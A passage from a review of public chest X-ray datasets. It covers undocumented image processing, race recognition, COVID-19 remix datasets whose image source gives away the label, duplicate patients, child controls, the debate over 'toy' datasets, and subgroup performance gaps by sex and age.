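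Shimron and colleagues accept that processed data can be useful for comparing one method with another, but point out that papers also compare absolute figures, such as how much faster a scan becomes. A group that uses raw data may then struggle to publish because its more realistic figure looks uncompetitive. Frenklak, Arefeen and Tamir (2025) study a related problem in *Theoretical Bounds on Parallel Imaging Implicit Data Crimes*, where software had already filled in some of the measurements in a dataset. They derive an upper limit on the resulting reconstruction error from the pattern of measurements that the scanner took.

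Only part of this applies to chest X-rays. Compression does not make the test easier for a model that detects pneumonia in the way it does for MRI reconstruction, because the model's label comes from a report that a radiologist wrote before anyone compressed the file. Compression can still raise the score if images with the disease were processed differently from images without it, as can happen when researchers copy the positive cases from publications. Software that sharpens or denoises chest X-rays is closer to the MRI case, because its developers also measure success against a stored image.

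The drop in performance on unprocessed data applies more directly to chest imaging. A chest model trained on equalised JPEGs may do worse on a hospital's own DICOM files, and a test on held-out JPEGs from the same dataset would not reveal this. The size of the drop could be very different, since a large pleural effusion stays visible after processing that would blur a cartilage tear. MIMIC-CXR-JPG also compresses its images much less, with a JPEG quality setting of 95 compared with 20 for the figures in the table.

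A visual check before release would not have prevented the MRI problem, because the images were suitable for their original purposes and nothing in them looked wrong. Researchers needed a description of how the images had been processed, and Shimron and colleagues' main advice to dataset creators is to provide a full one.

### Race, view and grey levels

Processing and scanner settings may also affect how well a model works for different racial groups. Gichoya and colleagues found in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that networks can recognise a patient's self-reported race from a chest X-ray, which radiologists cannot do. The networks scored between 0.92 and 0.99 even within groups of similar body-mass index. These findings raised the worry that a diagnostic model might use race as a shortcut.

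Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, examined how the way an X-ray is taken contributes to a model's recognition of race. According to the paper's full title, correcting for these technical factors also reduces underdiagnosis bias, in which a model wrongly reports sick patients as healthy more often in some groups than in others. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite the work as evidence that settings such as the view are major contributors to the recognition of race.

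The view differs between groups. In data from *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), 76% of frontal X-rays of white patients were taken with the beam passing from front to back, compared with 72% for Asian, 69% for Black and 66% for Hispanic patients. These differences are too small to explain much on their own. A model given only the view would separate white from Hispanic patients with an AUROC of 0.55.

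Grey levels can also reveal race. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, used only counts of how many pixels had each grey value, which removes all the anatomy. According to Sutariya and Petersen, race was still recognisable. Equalisation should remove most of this signal because it gives every image nearly the same counts, but applying a window from the file header can preserve it. Two conversions of the same X-rays could therefore differ in how much they reveal about race.

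Sutariya and Petersen tested three kinds of processing: cropping images to a box around the lungs, masking everything outside the lungs, and equalising contrast region by region. They trained a diagnostic model on 34,400 frontal images from MIMIC-CXR-JPG, one per patient, and then trained a classifier to predict race from the model's internal features.

| Processing | Race, MIMIC-CXR | Race, CheXpert | Disease, MIMIC-CXR | Disease, CheXpert |
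|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 |
| Masking | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 |
| Cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| Local equalisation | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.765 | 0.738 |

*All figures are AUROCs, averaged over five training runs.*

They recommend cropping, which made race harder to recognise on CheXpert and barely affected diagnosis. The evidence for this recommendation is weak. On MIMIC-CXR, cropping did not make race harder to recognise, and the average difference in diagnostic AUROC between racial groups grew slightly, from 0.033 to 0.035. On CheXpert, the difference shrank from 0.078 to 0.068. Masking made race hardest to recognise on CheXpert, but it also reduced diagnostic accuracy the most there and did not narrow the difference between groups.

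Local equalisation had almost no effect, but the MIMIC-CXR-JPG images had already been equalised before release, so the experiment cannot show what equalisation does to an unprocessed X-ray. The team would have had to start from the DICOM files to test that.

### A minimal record of processing

Dataset creators have good reasons to convert their images. Removing the header helps protect patients' privacy, and a standard JPEG version saves researchers time and makes their results easier to compare. The small version of CheXpert is 11 gigabytes and the large one is 440, a difference that matters to groups with slow connections or little storage.

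Privacy is a reason to remove names, dates and printed text. It is not a reason to leave out the window or the compression setting, which identify nobody. A record that serves both needs could consist of the conversion code, with the software versions, and a table with these entries for each image:

- the original width, height, number of grey levels and physical size of a pixel
- any reversal of black and white, the window applied, and whether it came from the header
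- the method of contrast adjustment, cropping and resizing, and the compression setting
- the position of any area that the team blacked out
- the scanner's maker and model, the view, and whether the machine was portable

A rare scanner model could help someone work out where a patient was treated, so dataset creators may need to group uncommon ones. Some entries will also be missing or uncertain. The headers of 20,367 PadChest images did not give the view, so Bustos and colleagues used a neural network to fill it in. They warn users not to train a view classifier on those entries. The view matters for diagnosis because a front-to-back X-ray makes the heart look larger than it is.

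The table would be easy to distribute because, at 100 characters an image, it would take up less than 40 megabytes for all of MIMIC-CXR. A hospital could use it to prepare its own X-rays in the same way as the training images, and researchers could use it to check whether processing varies with the disease.

A nodule erased by the conversion can be recovered only from the original images, which any approved MIMIC-CXR user can access. According to Garbin and colleagues, Stanford withheld its raw images to protect patients' privacy but kept them in the hospital's systems. When the originals are kept this way, the dataset's creators can still convert them again with a different window and release the result.

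## COVID-19 image collections assembled in 2020 and 2021

When COVID-19 began to spread in early 2020, researchers who wanted to train models on COVID-19 images found no hospital dataset to download. They used case collections instead, which gather images from teaching websites and publications and do not cover a defined group of patients. Other researchers merged these collections with older datasets and released the results under new names as remix datasets. Most people who assembled these datasets never had the original files, so if earlier processing had spoiled an image, they could not convert it again from the original.

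### The Cohen collection

Joseph Paul Cohen and two colleagues released the first public COVID-19 image collection in mid-February 2020. In March, Cohen, Morrison and Dao (2020) wrote in *COVID-19 Image Data Collection* that the collection could "dramatically improve identification of COVID-19". A longer paper by Cohen, Morrison and colleagues (2020), with the same main title, describes how the team built it.

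The team took figures from research papers by hand, using a program that extracts images from PDF files. They used scrapers, which copy web pages automatically, to collect images from Radiopaedia and Eurorad, two websites where radiologists publish teaching cases. More images came from the Italian society of radiology, the Hannover Medical School and Figure 1, a site where doctors share cases. The team then read the case notes for the diagnosis and for events such as admission to intensive care. By September 2020 they had 679 frontal X-rays of 412 people from 26 countries, and 468 of these images were labelled COVID-19.

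Cohen and colleagues write that many doctors were reluctant to share patients' images even with consent, and that researchers had to seek ethics approval separately at every hospital. Collecting images that were already public avoided both problems.

Cohen and colleagues had no control over what happened to an image between the hospital's archive and the published PDF. Doctors tend to publish clear or interesting cases, so the collection does not represent ordinary patients. They call it "very biased and unbalanced" as a benchmark and write that any clinical claim needs rigorous evaluation.

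Their tables show how the bias could mislead a model even before anyone merged the collection with another dataset. Only one of the 42 patients from Australia and New Zealand had COVID-19, compared with 91 of the 123 from southern Europe. COVID-19 accounted for 84% of the X-rays of patients lying down and 59% of those taken from back to front, the usual view for patients who can stand. A model could therefore improve its predictions by recognising the region or the patient's position.

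To limit such shortcuts, the team used no controls from other datasets, trained models on images from all continents but one, and tested them on images from the continent left out. The best model separated COVID-19 from other kinds of pneumonia with an AUROC of 0.58, barely better than guessing. The test included only 27 images without COVID-19, so the figure is imprecise, but it gave readers good reason to doubt the much higher scores other groups were reporting on the same images.

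### COVIDx and the Kaggle sets

In August 2020, the collection had only about 20 X-rays without any disease. Researchers who wanted healthy controls took them from elsewhere, and several released the combined sets. *On the Composition and Limitations of Publicly Available COVID-19 X-Ray Imaging Datasets* (Garcia Santa Cruz, Sölter and colleagues, 2020) traces which datasets were included in which others.

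One widely used remix is the COVID-19 radiography database on Kaggle, a website for sharing data and running competitions. *Can AI help in screening Viral and COVID-19 pneumonia?* (2020) describes how its makers found the images. They took 134 COVID-19 images from the Cohen collection, 60 from 43 recent articles and 32 from Radiopaedia, and added cases from the Italian society. Their normal and viral pneumonia images came from a children's hospital in Guangzhou, China. According to Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues, the only information supplied with each image was its source dataset.

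COVIDx is a larger dataset, compiled from existing ones to train a model called COVID-Net. It combines the Cohen collection and three other sources of COVID-19 cases with images from the RSNA pneumonia challenge, which are relabelled NIH X-rays. Trivedi, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning models for COVID-19 chest x-ray classification*, counted one image per patient in the version they used.

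| Source | Normal | Other pneumonia | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSNA challenge | 8,851 | 6,012 | 0 |
| Cohen collection | 0 | 28 | 289 |
| Actualmed (Spain) | 0 | 0 | 51 |
| Italian society, through the Kaggle database | 0 | 0 | 46 |
| Figure 1 | 0 | 0 | 35 |

An image's source almost perfectly predicts whether it is labeled COVID-19. A program that ignored the lungs and labeled every image from outside RSNA as COVID-19 would find all 421 cases and wrongly flag 28 of the 14,891 other patients, for a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 99.8%. The hospital was a strong but less complete predictor of pneumonia at Mount Sinai and NIH, since both had patients with and without it.

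COVID-Net had an accuracy of 93.3% on COVIDx and a sensitivity of 91% for COVID-19, according to *Validation of expert system enhanced deep learning algorithm for automated screening*. These figures cannot show whether the model recognised the disease, because it could have identified the COVID-19 images by their source alone.

### One patient through successive remixes

Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues found two records in COVIDx that almost certainly describe the same person. Both are of a 28-year-old man with a temperature of 39.1 °C, a cough and six days of fever, and the case notes match word for word. One record has the number 150 and the other COVID-00003a. The numbering styles suggest that his X-ray took the following route:

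1. A doctor posted the case on a website, probably Figure 1.
2. Cohen and colleagues copied it into their collection as patient 150.
3. The makers of a separate collection of Figure 1 cases copied it as patient COVID-00003a.
4. The makers of COVIDx merged both collections. They removed duplicates that had the same web address as their source, but this pair got through, perhaps because the two collections recorded the source differently.
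5. A researcher downloaded COVIDx and divided it by patient number, which now treated one man as two.

If that researcher randomly assigned 90% of patients to training and 10% to testing, there would be an 18% chance that one of the two records ended up in training and the other in testing. The model would then be tested on a patient it had been trained on. The Cohen copy may also be in another dataset, because a company called V7 combined the Cohen cases with the images of the Guangzhou children. Anyone who added that dataset to COVIDx could have ended up with a third copy.

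The evidence that this pair is a duplicate is the matching notes, not a comparison of the images. In their later review, Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues cite the pair as an example of duplicates across training and test data, but the table in their earlier paper does not show which set either record was in. The number of such pairs is also unknown.

Some overlaps involved entire datasets. One Kaggle dataset was a copy of the Cohen collection, and two research groups mixed it with the original as if it held new cases. Gomes and colleagues (2020) trained a model on the Cohen collection and validated it on the Hannover images, which the Cohen collection already included.

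The overlap was probably partial at first, because in September 2020 the Cohen collection had 142 frontal images from western Europe or an unknown location, while the Hannover set had about 240. Even a partial overlap means the validation could not show how the model would perform on new patients.

### Adult cases and child controls

The children in the Guangzhou dataset were between one and five years old. In August 2020 the youngest patient in the Cohen collection was 20 and the average age was 54. If a dataset takes its COVID-19 cases from the Cohen collection and its controls from the Guangzhou dataset, all the cases are adults and all the controls are children, so a model can classify every image correctly by judging age. This is easy because a small child's ribs, heart and lungs look different from an adult's.

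*A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images* (Maguolo and Nanni, 2020) describes an early study with exactly this design, which combined 50 COVID-19 images from the Cohen collection with 50 healthy ones from a Kaggle copy of the Guangzhou set and reported an accuracy of 98%. The original version of COVIDx also used child controls. Its makers later switched to the RSNA images, which removed the age difference, but the COVID-19 and control images still came from different sources.

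Statistical adjustment cannot correct a dataset in which every adult has COVID-19. If some adults did not have the disease, researchers could give them more weight in training. Without any such adults, researchers cannot use the data to separate the effect of age from the effect of the disease, and Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues knew of no method for doing so.

This is good evidence for the weak version of the claim about unreviewed release. Each problem could have been found in an hour or less. A radiologist who opened a few images from each class would have noticed the images of children at once, and a table of labels by source would have shown the problem in COVIDx.

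### The review of public COVID-19 datasets

Garcia Santa Cruz, Bossa and colleagues (2021), in *Public Covid-19 X-ray datasets and their impact on model bias*, asked how many public datasets had enough documentation for anyone to judge their bias. They found 112 COVID-19 X-ray datasets through Google's dataset search engine. They also searched papers from January 2020 to March 2021 on PubMed (an index of medical journals) and two preprint servers, and found 64 potentially relevant datasets that those papers had used.

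They excluded a dataset if any of the following applied:

- It had no real COVID-19 cases.
- It consisted of images with no further information, or with nothing except their origin.
- It was a case collection, because its images had not come from patients enrolled under a single protocol.
- It was a remix. A remix carries at least the risks of its sources, and a model may learn to recognise those sources.

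Three of the 112 datasets from the search engine passed. Nine of the 64 from the papers passed, including the same three. Most of the undocumented or remixed datasets from the search engine were on Kaggle.

| Dataset | Country | Patients | Images | Selection of patients described | Scanner described |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIMCV-COVID19 | Spain | 7,944 | 23,380 | Yes | Yes |
| Brixia | Italy | 2,351 | 4,703 | Yes | Yes |
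| HM Hospitales | Spain | 2,307 | 2,310 | Yes | Yes |
| AIforCOVID | Italy | 983 | 983 | Yes | Yes |
| COVIDGR | Spain | 852 | 852 | Unclear | No |
| RICORD | Turkey, US, Canada, Brazil | 361 | 998 | Yes | Yes |
| Actualmed | Not stated | 215 | 238 | No | No |
| COVID-19-AR | US | 105 | 256 | Yes | Yes |
| ML Hannover | Germany | 71 | 243 | Unclear | No |

*The BIMCV and COVIDGR figures add patients with and without COVID-19.*

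Readers can assess the bias of only these nine datasets, and that bias is not necessarily low. Only three come with any stated limitations, and none includes a proper measure of its likely errors. Most include the patients' age and sex but little else about them. Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues conclude that almost none has enough information to guarantee a model with a low risk of bias.

The standard was lenient enough for Actualmed to pass even though its makers published no paper on it and did not explain how they assigned the labels. In their earlier overview, Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues found that COVID-19 was significantly more common in Actualmed's front-to-back X-rays, the view that hospitals often use for patients who cannot get out of bed. A model could use the view as a shortcut, like the ward at Mount Sinai.

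The team then counted which datasets 201 peer-reviewed papers had used. The categories overlap because many papers combined several datasets.

| Type of dataset | Share of the 201 papers |
|---|---|
| Any case collection | 70% |
| The Cohen collection | 68% |
| Datasets from before the pandemic | 60% |
| Remixes | About a third |
| Private datasets | 17% |

Of the nine better-documented datasets, only Actualmed, the worst documented of them, appeared in more than two papers. Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues suggest that researchers needed time to discover the others, since no paper in their sample mentioned any of the nine before November 2020.

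Timing can only be part of the explanation. The team's August 2020 overview already lists Hannover, Actualmed, COVID-19-AR, HM Hospitales and a first version of the BIMCV set. Some of these required registration, while researchers could download the Cohen collection without registering. Journals can take months to publish a paper, so many research groups had probably finished their experiments by August.

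The 68% figure includes any use of the Cohen collection, even for a small part of the training data, so it does not mean that two thirds of the models were worthless. Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues accept that flawed datasets can be used for pre-training, in which a model learns general features before it trains on better images, but they ask that such models be tested on suitable external data.

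### Experiments on source recognition

Maguolo and Nanni tested whether a network could tell datasets apart with most of the lungs hidden. They used the NIH images, CheXpert, the Guangzhou pediatric images and 144 frontal images from the Cohen collection. They resized each image so that its shorter side was 360 pixels and blacked out a central square of up to 300 by 300 pixels. A network trained on the remaining border distinguished any two of the datasets with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.999.

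They then trained networks to separate the Cohen images from two of the other datasets and tested them on the third. The lungs were still hidden, so without dataset bias the AUROC would have been about 0.5. It was 0.68 when the third dataset was NIH, 0.62 when it was CheXpert and about 0.4 when it was the Guangzhou children. The networks had learned to recognise the control datasets used in training and labelled nearly everything else COVID-19, including the children's images.

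This does not show that published COVID-19 models used such clues. Tartaglione, Barbano and colleagues (2020), in *Unveiling COVID-19 from Chest X-ray with deep learning*, came closer to showing it by testing such models on patients from a single hospital. They collected 447 X-rays from people who came to a large hospital in Turin with fever or breathing problems in the second half of March 2020. All of them had a swab test, so the positive and negative images came from the same place and the same two weeks.

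| Model | AUROC, Cohen images | AUROC, Turin | Sensitivity, Turin | Specificity, Turin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-Net | 0.85 | 0.55 | 12% | 98% |
| ResNet-18 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 91% | 20% |

COVID-Net classified almost every Turin patient as negative, while ResNet-18, a standard network that Tartaglione and colleagues trained on the Cohen images, classified most of them as positive. ResNet-18 had a perfect score on the Cohen images, but the test set contained only 15 images, ten of them positive. Detecting all ten is compatible with a true sensitivity of about 70%. The team used such a small test set because earlier papers had split the data the same way.

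They also measured the effect of adding negative images from another dataset. They trained ResNet-18 on Turin images with additional negatives from either Guangzhou or RSNA, then varied the test data in the same way.

| Additional negatives in training | Test: Turin only | Test: Turin and Guangzhou | Test: Turin and RSNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guangzhou children | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| RSNA | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.90 |

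*All figures are AUROCs, for a network pre-trained on RSNA images.*

Each model did well only when the test included negatives from the same dataset as its additional training images. Both scored little better than guessing on Turin patients alone. The team had already cropped the images to the lungs and equalised the contrast, so neither step had removed the clues to which dataset an image came from.

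According to *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021), DeGrave and colleagues found that networks classified most images using regions outside the lungs. In *Bias Analysis on Public X-Ray Image Datasets of Pneumonia and COVID-19 Patients* (2021), Catala, Igual and colleagues found significant bias in several released datasets that mix images from before and during the pandemic. They warn that published results may be too optimistic.

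### An attempted correction

Robinson, Trivedi and colleagues (2021; final version published by Trivedi and colleagues) tried to train a model on COVIDx that could not use an image's source dataset to make the diagnosis. The model has two outputs, one for the diagnosis and one for the source dataset. Training rewards the shared part of the network for features that help with the diagnosis and penalises it for features that reveal the dataset. The team compared this penalty with the two steps that had failed in Turin, hiding everything outside the lungs and equalising the contrast. They tested each version on about 31,500 non-public X-rays from a group of Chinese hospitals.

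| Method | Diagnosis, COVIDx | Source, COVIDx | Diagnosis, Chinese hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| Lungs only, equalised | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Penalty | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Penalty, lungs only, equalised | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.71 |

*AUROCs, averaged over the classes. The rows are for a network pre-trained on older chest X-rays.*

The penalty removed nearly all the information about the source and improved the external result. As the external score rose, the internal one fell, so a group that looked only at COVIDx would have chosen the version with the worst external result. The best external AUROC was 0.73, from a network pre-trained on everyday photographs. Even so, no version correctly classified more than half of the external images, averaged across the three classes.

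Source recognition cannot explain the entire failure. Nearly all the normal and other pneumonia images in COVIDx come from RSNA, so a model has to use something besides the source to tell them apart. An average of 0.55 over the three classes means that the ordinary model also did badly at this in China. Differences in scanners, image processing and labelling probably contributed, and the penalty addresses those only to the extent that they also occur within COVIDx.

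Models scored lower in tests without this source problem. Maguolo and Nanni cite a model that scored 0.80 on a private Italian dataset with equal numbers of positive and negative training images. Cohen and colleagues cite a system that scored 0.81, about as good as six human readers. These results suggest that chest X-rays carry some information about COVID-19, but much less than the near-perfect scores on merged datasets implied.

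### Half the cases in the dataset, one in twenty at the clinic

Public COVID-19 datasets had a far higher proportion of positive cases than most clinics would see, which makes a model's positive predictive value look too high. A model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a positive predictive value of 90% when half the patients have COVID-19, but only 32% when one in twenty does.

| Share of patients with COVID-19 | Correct flags | False flags | Positive predictive value |
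|---|---|---|---|
| 69% (frontal images in the Cohen collection) | 621 | 31 | 95% |
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |

*Per 1,000 patients.*

Dataset creators can reasonably include many positive cases, because training a model requires them. But it is a mistake to quote the positive predictive value or accuracy from such a dataset as if it applied to a clinic.

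In the field study *COVID-19 screening in low resource settings using artificial intelligence for chest radiographs*, 168 of 3,231 people with a chest X-ray (5.2%) tested positive for COVID-19, close to the 5% in the table. The AI system CAD4COVID-XRay had an AUROC of 0.60. A radiologist who read a sample of the images had a sensitivity of at most 30% and a specificity of 73%. With those figures, a positive reading would raise a person's chance of having COVID-19 from 5.2% to 5.7%.

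The radiologist saw nothing abnormal in 65% of the people who tested positive and 60% of those who tested negative. Better training data would not have helped much with these patients, because many of them had no visible lung disease. Cohen and colleagues point out that, partly for this reason, radiological societies advised in spring 2020 against diagnosing COVID-19 from imaging alone. Positive images made up 69% of their own collection, and most came from patients who were ill enough, or whose cases were striking enough, for a doctor to publish.

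### Faults of the data and faults of method

The best-known review of this research is by Roberts and colleagues (2021), and the University of Cambridge has summarised it. They searched for papers from January to early October 2020 that described models for diagnosing COVID-19, or predicting its course, from chest X-rays or CT scans. They found 2,212 studies, of which 415 remained after an initial screening and 62 after a quality screening. They concluded that none of the 62 models was of potential clinical use.

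This result cannot be blamed on the public datasets alone, because the review also covers models trained on private data and CT scans, and many of its criticisms concern what researchers did with their data. Some researchers trained and tested models on the same images, others did not say where their data came from, and many had no radiologist or clinician on the team. Roberts and colleagues also criticise the use of children's images as controls. They also criticise "Frankenstein datasets", public sets that had changed and merged over time until nobody could reproduce the original results.

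The table sorts the main faults by origin.

| Fault | Origin | Check that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching cases in place of ordinary patients | Data | None; the documentation could only warn users |
| Child controls | Data in a ready-made remix, method if the researchers merged the sets themselves | Opening a few images |
| COVID-19 cases and controls from different sources | Data in a ready-made remix, method if the researchers merged the sets themselves | A table of labels by source |
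| One patient under two numbers | Data | Comparing images and case notes |
| Validation images also in the training set | Method | Reading the list of sources |
| No test at another hospital, or a test on 15 images | Method | Peer review of the paper |

Review before release could have prevented the faults in a ready-made combination of datasets, but it would not have stopped researchers from merging two sound datasets badly. For example, the RSNA images had radiologists' labels and were suitable for their intended purpose, but they were misleading as controls for COVID-19 cases from other sources.

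The Cohen collection is a harder case. A reviewer could have listed its biases, but Cohen and colleagues did so themselves, and about two thirds of the 201 papers still used the collection. Written warnings evidently did not stop people from using it. A reviewer with the power to block the release could have prevented this, but researchers would then have had no public COVID-19 images in February and March 2020.

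### The exchange over "toy" datasets

In November 2020 a radiology journal published *COVID-19, AI enthusiasts, and toy datasets*, a letter by the computer scientist Hamid Tizhoosh and Jennifer Fratesi, who works in a hospital imaging department. Tizhoosh and Fratesi object that people without medical training were collecting images from the internet and publishing models trained on them. They call these collections toy datasets, mainly because engineers had made them without clinical experts and partly because they were small. They cite the Cohen collection and COVIDx, both of which they had looked at in March, when COVIDx still included children as controls.

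They feared that such work would give patients false hope, mislead funders and health officials, and teach bad habits to young scientists and radiologists. The harms to patients and policy were predictions, for which they offer no evidence. They also thought that peer review might at least keep such work out of mainstream radiology. This was too optimistic, since all 201 papers counted by Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues had passed peer review.

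The description "without clinical experts" also does not quite fit the Cohen collection. Dao, one of its three founders, was in a university department of medicine, and radiologists later scored disease severity in some of the images. The diagnoses came from published case notes, many of which recorded a positive laboratory test. The collection's main weakness is its selection of patients, which a radiologist on the team could not have changed.

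In *Letter to the Editor*, Sérgio Dias and Pedro Lopes of FastCompChem, a Portuguese start-up, replied that they had used the Cohen collection themselves. They agreed that professionally curated data are better, but argued that a toy dataset still has value if its images contain the patterns of the disease and radiologists have validated them. The Cohen collection was available quickly, so they could start developing an algorithm while they arranged a study in Portuguese hospitals to measure the algorithm's real accuracy and decide whether to retrain it.

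They write that medical images have 4,096 to 65,536 shades of grey, far more than the eye can distinguish, and that a computer may find information there that doctors miss. This part of their case does not suit the data they used, because images from PDFs and websites have usually lost those extra shades.

In *Reply to the Letter to the Editor*, Tizhoosh and Fratesi concede that such data may be fine for first laboratory experiments. But they oppose publishing the results or releasing the trained models, and add that a later, better paper does not undo the damage. The two sides therefore disagree less about the datasets than about when to publish. Dias and Lopes wanted clinical validation to follow early development, whereas Tizhoosh and Fratesi wanted nothing made public until that validation was done.

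The experiments support using these images to build and debug software, provided that nobody treats the scores as evidence of accuracy. They also suggest that Dias and Lopes would have needed to do more than adjust their algorithm, since the models tested in Turin had learned little that carried over to new patients. But publication had a benefit that Tizhoosh and Fratesi don't mention. COVID-Net's makers had released the code and the trained model, so Tartaglione and colleagues could test it in Turin. They posted their results in April 2020, within weeks of the release.

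Dias and Lopes defended the use of toy datasets when nothing else was available. Other COVID-19 data were available by the second half of 2020, but researchers have continued to use the Cohen collection. *Toward Multi-Modal Deep Learning for Pulmonary Disease Classification* (2026) uses 668 of its images, 478 of them labelled COVID-19. The study avoids several of the early mistakes by taking its controls from the same collection, keeping each patient's images together and stating that the data are small, unbalanced and drawn from case reports.

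## Patient groups missing from the data

The merged COVID-19 datasets that used children as controls contained no healthy adults. Most gaps in public chest imaging data are less extreme. A dataset may include some women, elderly people or Black patients, and a model trained on it may still make more mistakes with them than with other patients.

### How a dataset can fail a group

A patient group may have few members in a dataset. Women aged 60 and over account for 9.4% of the images in ChestX-ray14, according to *Hybrid Vision Transformer-GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026). A model therefore has fewer images of them to learn from, and a test on them gives a less precise result. Collecting images from more of these patients helps with both problems.

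One group may also be sicker or healthier than other patients. If most young people in a dataset have clear lungs, a model that can tell age from an X-ray may treat youth as a sign of health and miss disease in a young patient. Researchers can partly correct for this by weighting the training data or choosing a different threshold.

The labels may also be less accurate for some patient groups than for others. Doctors miss chronic obstructive pulmonary disease more often in Black patients than in white patients, according to evidence cited in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). If a label is taken from a report that missed the disease, the label will miss it too.

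Researchers write about missing patients more than about unequal labels. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a systematic review from October 2026, classed 38% of the instances of bias it found as representation problems and 19% as labelling problems. These figures measure how often papers discuss each problem, not how much harm it does.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also counted who appears in three of the large datasets.

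| Share of images | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | ChestX-ray14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 48% | 41% | 44% |
| Aged 20 or under | 2% | 1% | 6% |
| Over 80 | 7% | 16% | 1% |
| Black patients | 19% | – | – |
| Hispanic patients | 6% | – | – |
| Patients with Medicaid | 9% | – | – |

*Medicaid is US public insurance for people with low incomes. CheXpert and ChestX-ray14 had no data on race or insurance at the time.*

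ChestX-ray14 contains roughly 6,800 images of patients aged 20 or under, which is hard to reconcile with Rafferty and Rajan's statement that it includes only adults.

### Training with too few women

*Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues, 2020) tests what happens when a group is underrepresented in training data. The team trained a standard network to recognise the 14 findings in ChestX-ray14, varying the share of women in the training data from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points. Men and women had the same number of cases of each disease, so differences in prevalence could not explain the result. The team repeated the experiment with 20 random splits of the data, each containing 48,568 images, and confirmed the results on CheXpert and with two other types of network.

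Models trained only on men did worse on women, and vice versa. When one sex made up 25% of the training data, the average AUROC for that sex was significantly lower than when the sexes were equally represented. A model trained on balanced data did about as well on each sex as a model trained on that sex alone. The paper shows the AUROCs only as plots, but a later team that ran a similar experiment describes the drop as not large.

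Women account for 41% to 48% of the images in the three datasets above, so the imbalance between the sexes probably does less harm there than it did in the experiment, where the share was 25%.

Balancing the training data also does not remove every gap in performance. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias?*, used one image per patient, because some patients in ChestX-ray14 have as many as 184. On ChestX-ray14, their models detected pneumothorax better in men than in women, even when trained only on images of women. On CheXpert, the models did better on women. When the team trained a model on one dataset and tested it on the other, a large gap appeared only in tests on ChestX-ray14.

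One proposed cause was breast tissue, which can hide part of the lung. Weng and colleagues cropped out the lower two fifths of every image, and the gap remained. A difference in anatomy should also produce a gap in the same direction at both hospitals. Weng and colleagues conclude that the main causes lie in the datasets, though they could not identify those causes.

Chest drains may be one of the causes. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found drains in 49.5% of men with pneumothorax in ChestX-ray14 and 42.8% of women, which would make the men's cases easier for a model that relies on drains. In CheXpert, 23.0% of men without pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 14.7% of women, which would cause more false alarms in men. Both differences fit the direction of the gaps. But with the AUROCs that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured for cases with and without drains (0.94 and 0.77), the difference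 in ChestX-ray14 would raise the men's score by only about 0.01. (These drain rates are well below the 80% that Oakden-Rayner found, perhaps because they count patients, and patients with drains have more X-rays each.)

### The COVID-19 study of sex and age

Álvarez-Rodríguez, de Moura and colleagues (2022), in *Does imbalance in chest X-ray datasets produce biased deep learning approaches?*, found only a small effect of sex. They used 700 COVID-19 images and 700 others. They varied the share of men among the COVID-19 patients from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points, while keeping the other patients half women. They compared COVID-19 images with normal images, images of other pneumonia, and a mixture of the two. Average accuracy stayed between 97.0% and 98.9% in all 33 combinations.

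If every COVID-19 patient in the training data is a man, a model could learn that women do not have the disease. The study's steady accuracy is weak evidence that sex balance is unimportant. The COVID-19 images came from a Spanish hospital group and the others from the RSNA challenge, so a model could identify COVID-19 by the source of the image without using the patient's sex. The paper's main results also combine men and women, which could hide a difference between them.

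Age had a clearer effect. The team trained models on a single age group, such as people in their fifties, and tested them on the others. Accuracy was highest for patients close in age to the training group, though it mostly stayed above 90%.

### Subgroup results on three datasets

Rafferty and Rajan compared age and sex groups within CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and PadChest, using one network per dataset. The table shows each group's share of the images, then its AUROC averaged over six labels.

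| Group | CheXpert | ChestX-ray14 | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 34%; 0.80 | 45%; 0.90 | 53%; 0.91 |
| Men | 66%; 0.85 | 55%; 0.93 | 47%; 0.96 |
| Under 40 | 19%; 0.60 | 32%; 0.85 | 6%; 0.68 |
| 40 to 64 | 49%; 0.88 | 56%; 0.94 | 31%; 0.97 |
| 65 and over | 32%; 0.75 | 12%; 0.61 | 63%; 0.82 |

The paper concludes that performance closely follows each group's share of the training data, but its PadChest results contradict this. Performance there was lower for women than for men, although women were the majority. It was also well below that of the middle age group for patients aged 65 and over, who made up nearly two thirds of the images. The paper also says that performance was worst for patients under 40 in all three datasets, but in ChestX-ray14 it was worse for the oldest group.

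Some of these scores are based on very few images. The test set was a tenth of the PadChest subset, about 2,080 images, and only about 130 of those would show patients under 40. Because those 130 are spread over six labels, the rarer diseases would have only a handful of positive cases in this age group.

### Missed disease by sex, age, race and insurance

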